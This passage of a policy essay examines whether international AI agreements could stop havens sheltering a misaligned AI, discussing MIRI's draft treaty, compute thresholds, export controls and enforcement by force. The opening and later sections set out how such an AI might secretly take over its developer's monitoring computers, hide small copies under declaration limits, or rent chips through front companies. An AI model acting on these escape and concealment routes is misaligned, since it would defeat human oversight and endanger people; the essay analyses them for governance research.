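A misaligned AI might be better off staying with its developer than fleeing to another country. In Shulman's main scenario, the AI takes over the computers on which its developer trains and monitors it instead of escaping, hides the takeover, and lets people go on building data centres for it. Giant server farms are few and easy to identify, so an AI that fled to one in a hostile country would attract attention. If it stayed, it would have access to the best chips in the world and a staff who believed nothing was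 wrong.

This is a serious objection, and the location of compute supports it. The United States has 72% of recent AI compute, so an American data centre is the most useful place for a misaligned AI to hide, just as Delaware turned out to be an easy place to buy an anonymous company. The objection is weaker if the developer discovers the misalignment, because an AI that could no longer stay would have to settle for worse hardware in a haven.

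Sceptics can also argue that a data centre is an easy target, since it can't change its name and sail away like a tanker, and its heat and power lines are hard to conceal. Shulman agreed that the authorities could physically destroy an AI's servers until the AI had secure infrastructure or some hold over human society. This seems right if the host is small and weak, but much less so if it is a nuclear power, as European navies have found with tankers that raise the Russian flag. It would also be far harder to find 1,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse than a giant data centre.

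Above all, the AI in these scenarios may never exist. It has to be misaligned, capable of long-term planning, able to escape, and persuasive or lucky enough to find a host that won't expose it. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6%. They aren't independent, though, since an AI good at planning would probably be good at finding a host too. The record of human havens is evidence only about the fourth condition. It suggests that some jurisdiction is usually willing to shelter those who pay if the damage falls on other countries, but it offers much less guidance about whether one would shelter an AI that might take over the host country itself.

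## Could an international agreement on AI deal with holdouts?

A government that sheltered a misaligned AI today would not be breaking an AI treaty, because no binding international agreement limits the most capable systems. The most detailed proposal would have the United States and China cut off chips to any country that does not join. That could be a stronger chokepoint than any in tax or shipping, as long as both countries followed the rules themselves. But it would do much more to stop a holdout from training a powerful new AI than to stop it from running an existing one.

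### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, but only if they offer those models in Europe. In the United States, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Biden administration had earlier signed a treaty on AI and human rights. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, complain that many such texts state broad principles with little detail on how to carry them out.

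In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

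Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase could mean almost anything. None of this limits which AI models a company may train.

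### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether their governments properly supervised AI developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. These bans could be a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with holdouts would risk losing its certificate.

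The models for dealing with holdouts are the Financial Action Task Force and the UN agencies for shipping and aviation. The aviation agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States stops airlines from adding US routes if their home country's oversight falls short. Even a safe airline can face this restriction, which gives it a reason to lobby its government to improve its oversight.

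Once an agreement had enough members, staying out would become less profitable as more countries joined. Suppose an uncertified country earns $10 billion a year by selling AI services to 100 equal-sized markets. Each market that closes to it costs it $100 million a year, so after 95 have closed it earns only $500 million. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol in the same way. Tax havens have the opposite incentive, because a haven's customers become more valuable to it as its rivals close.

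This works only on countries that want to export. A government that wanted an AI for spying or weapons research would lose little. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so every country's military would be exempt. Goods that embody AI are also harder to recognise than ozone-depleting chemicals. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas but can't tell whether a foreign AI helped design it.

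Most countries also seem very unlikely to refuse American software because an evaluator had given the United States a failing grade. They exempted American companies from the minimum tax under much less pressure. Another problem is that countries could comply only on paper, but evaluators could test for this using the method of the shell-company experiment. They could pose as suspicious-looking customers, ask cloud companies in each country to rent them thousands of chips, and see which ones asked questions.

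### A coalition led by the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, think developers are not on track to ensure that an AI far smarter than people would be safe. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards such an AI, possibly for decades. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used and counts chips in H100 equivalents.

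| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve it |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

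These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have forbidden it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists could afford. A technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

Members would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If somebody produced credible evidence of a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the coalition's request. Whistleblowers would receive asylum.

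Non-members would get much harsher treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them any other advanced chips. The draft's broad definition of advanced chips covers many of the chips in ordinary electronics. Non-members could still rent AI chips in members' monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban that too.

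A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its larger groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or let inspectors disable them. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it went on to build weapons. But a government determined to leave could refuse to comply.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once the two leading powers have done so. They think some would come to fear superintelligence too, others would want to own chips without being treated as a threat, and sanctions could persuade the rest. They accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as joint declarations and secure communication channels. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of those steps.

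### What could a holdout do with the chips it already has?

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at an optimistic level of efficiency would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The table extends this calculation to larger sites and to a training run 100 times bigger. It assumes that efficiency stays the same, so it understates how long the larger sites would take.

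| H100s at the site | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Could other countries find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | No monitoring required |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the draft's main limit in less than two weeks. But the limit is deliberately set below the level that Scher and colleagues expect to be dangerous. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ operations, a site small enough to stay hidden would take years to train it, and a site large enough to train it in months would probably attract attention.

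Better methods would gradually undo this protection. Researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the 1,000-chip site could then train it in 12 days.

This is why the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce against a haven, because researchers can move more easily than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a frontier model, and a small state could easily house that many. If researchers there published what they learned, every hidden site could use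 it, so a single country that welcomed them could weaken the controls everywhere else.

The draft does less about an AI that already exists. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example fits on thirteen H100s, so a misaligned AI of that size could run on a group of chips that even a member country would not have to declare. A government could therefore join, obey every limit on training and still shelter a small number of copies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would also have to control how people run AI models, which would take much more intrusive measures. They use this to argue for acting early.

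### Could the United States or China exempt itself?

The draft's governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A challenge inspection, the kind that follows a tip about a secret site, would need the council's approval. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, but no other state would have that power unless it joined the council.

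Each country would still have other ways to watch its rival. Inspectors would work permanently at the declared sites, and members could not hide sites from one another's satellites. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. But these methods are weakest against an undeclared site of about 1,000 chips, where an inspection would be most useful.

One defense of the veto is that neither power would join without it. An agreement between the two alone would still cover most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A great power that exempted itself would therefore become a problem much sooner than small holdouts would.

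The veto would make it harder to recruit everyone else. India or France would have to declare its chips to a council that could order inspections on its territory without its consent. Nuclear treaties are similarly unequal, yet 191 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons.

### Would regulators apply the rules?

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year halt to the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Governments would ban systems that improve other AIs or escape their environments, and developers would need a licence for models above a certain size. The plan relies on national regulators independent enough to shut down a company's project against politicians' wishes.

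China is a difficult place to set up such a regulator, because its agencies answer to the government and the Communist Party. Local officials also benefit when an AI company in their city grows, so they could shield it from the regulator. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI company might also train several models that each fell below the licensing threshold and then combine them, and its paperwork for each model would still be accurate.

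An agreement may not need national regulators to be independent of their governments. International inspectors visit Chinese civil nuclear sites even though China's nuclear regulators are part of the state they supervise. MIRI's draft follows that example more closely than *A Narrow Path* does, because it would have foreign inspectors check the chips, so no one would have to trust a national agency. Enforcement depends on politics in the United States too, as the American ownership register showed.

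Inspections don't solve the problem of a government that changes its mind. China still needs foreign chips, so it would lose a lot by breaking an agreement now. Once it could make enough of its own, it would lose much less, and the United States would know this when signing.

### Are chips easier to control than money?

Those who think an agreement could deal with holdouts can point to the chip supply chain. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and Scher and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three firms dominate the special memory these chips need. An island that could easily pass a bank-secrecy law or open a ship registry couldn't open a chip factory. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a holdout that lost its supply would fall further behind each year.

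TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims, so Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The record of export controls is less encouraging, because the United States, which controls the chokepoint, has allowed some chip sales to its main rival. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some chips bound for China and began to consider each case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule in the Federal Register lets a company ship to China up to half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users.

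Chinese companies also rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls on shipments didn't forbid this. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an American think tank's estimate that rented foreign machines could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Smuggling adds to this supply. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies that it diverted any to China.

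On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict renting as well. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the restricted countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer.

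Like FATCA, this rule is one country's attempt to bind companies everywhere. It is also meant to anticipate displacement, so most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, and the US government can add other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for companies with American headquarters. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

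But a data centre operator can obey the rule only if it knows who its customers' beneficial owners are, such as whether a company in Dubai has a parent in Shanghai, and this is the same problem as before. A threshold of 750 H100s is also 47 times the limit in MIRI's draft. It may be low enough to hamper a company that wants to train a leading model, but a misaligned AI could stay under it by renting 700 chips through a front company.

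Tighter controls would also make smuggling more profitable. An H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025. If the price doubled outside the agreement, anyone who moved 1,000 chips across a border would earn an extra $31 million, and a government could take a share in return for allowing it. Like tax havens, the remaining smuggling routes would become more valuable as others closed.

McBride and Thierer think these difficulties make a treaty a mistake. They argue that nuclear weapons needed rare materials and had an obvious purpose, whereas training an AI is quickly becoming affordable for more countries. Checking compliance would require access to models and data that companies and governments are unlikely to give. In their view, authoritarian states would cheat, and the United States would have given up its lead for nothing.

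The point about access is persuasive, since MIRI's draft would let inspectors examine all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. The point about cost is less decisive, because Scher and colleagues agree that cheaper training would weaken an agreement but conclude that governments should therefore sign one sooner. McBride and Thierer propose that the United States stay ahead, which would protect it from a Chinese AI but wouldn't help much if the misaligned system were American.

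Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and released the weights of many. Nobody can recall the published weights. The draft accepts that people will keep using these models and tries only to prevent large amounts of further training.

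Chips seem easier to police than money if someone needs 10,000 of them in one place, but not much easier if they need only a few dozen. Whether one holdout could defeat the agreement therefore depends on how large a dangerous training run has to be, which nobody knows.

### Could coercing holdouts start a war?

If sanctions fail, MIRI's draft allows members to sabotage a holdout's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would need credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, and would normally have to try other measures first. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

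The holdout would have made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks. Many governments would not accept that training a computer program is an armed attack, and they might see the strike as one. A country that joined and registered its chips would also have told the others where to strike if relations broke down.

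Scher and colleagues reply that powerful states would consider force anyway if they believed a foreign project could kill everyone. Writing the threat into the treaty makes it clearer, which might deter the project, and allows limits on how force is used. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the government. Thailand's occupation of a Cambodian scam compound months after the fighting shows why such limits would be useful.

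However, the limits depend on the council to enforce them. It would review each strike but can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

The draft's precedents for military action also involve countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998. For North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, the draft cites sanctions as an example of the response to its nuclear programme.

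The acceptable risk of war depends on how dangerous the project seems. A government that thought the project had a 10% chance of causing human extinction might accept a real risk of nuclear war to stop it. One that put the chance at 0.1% would probably consider a strike on the data centre more dangerous than the data centre itself. If the holdout's allies also put the chance that low, they might come to its defence.
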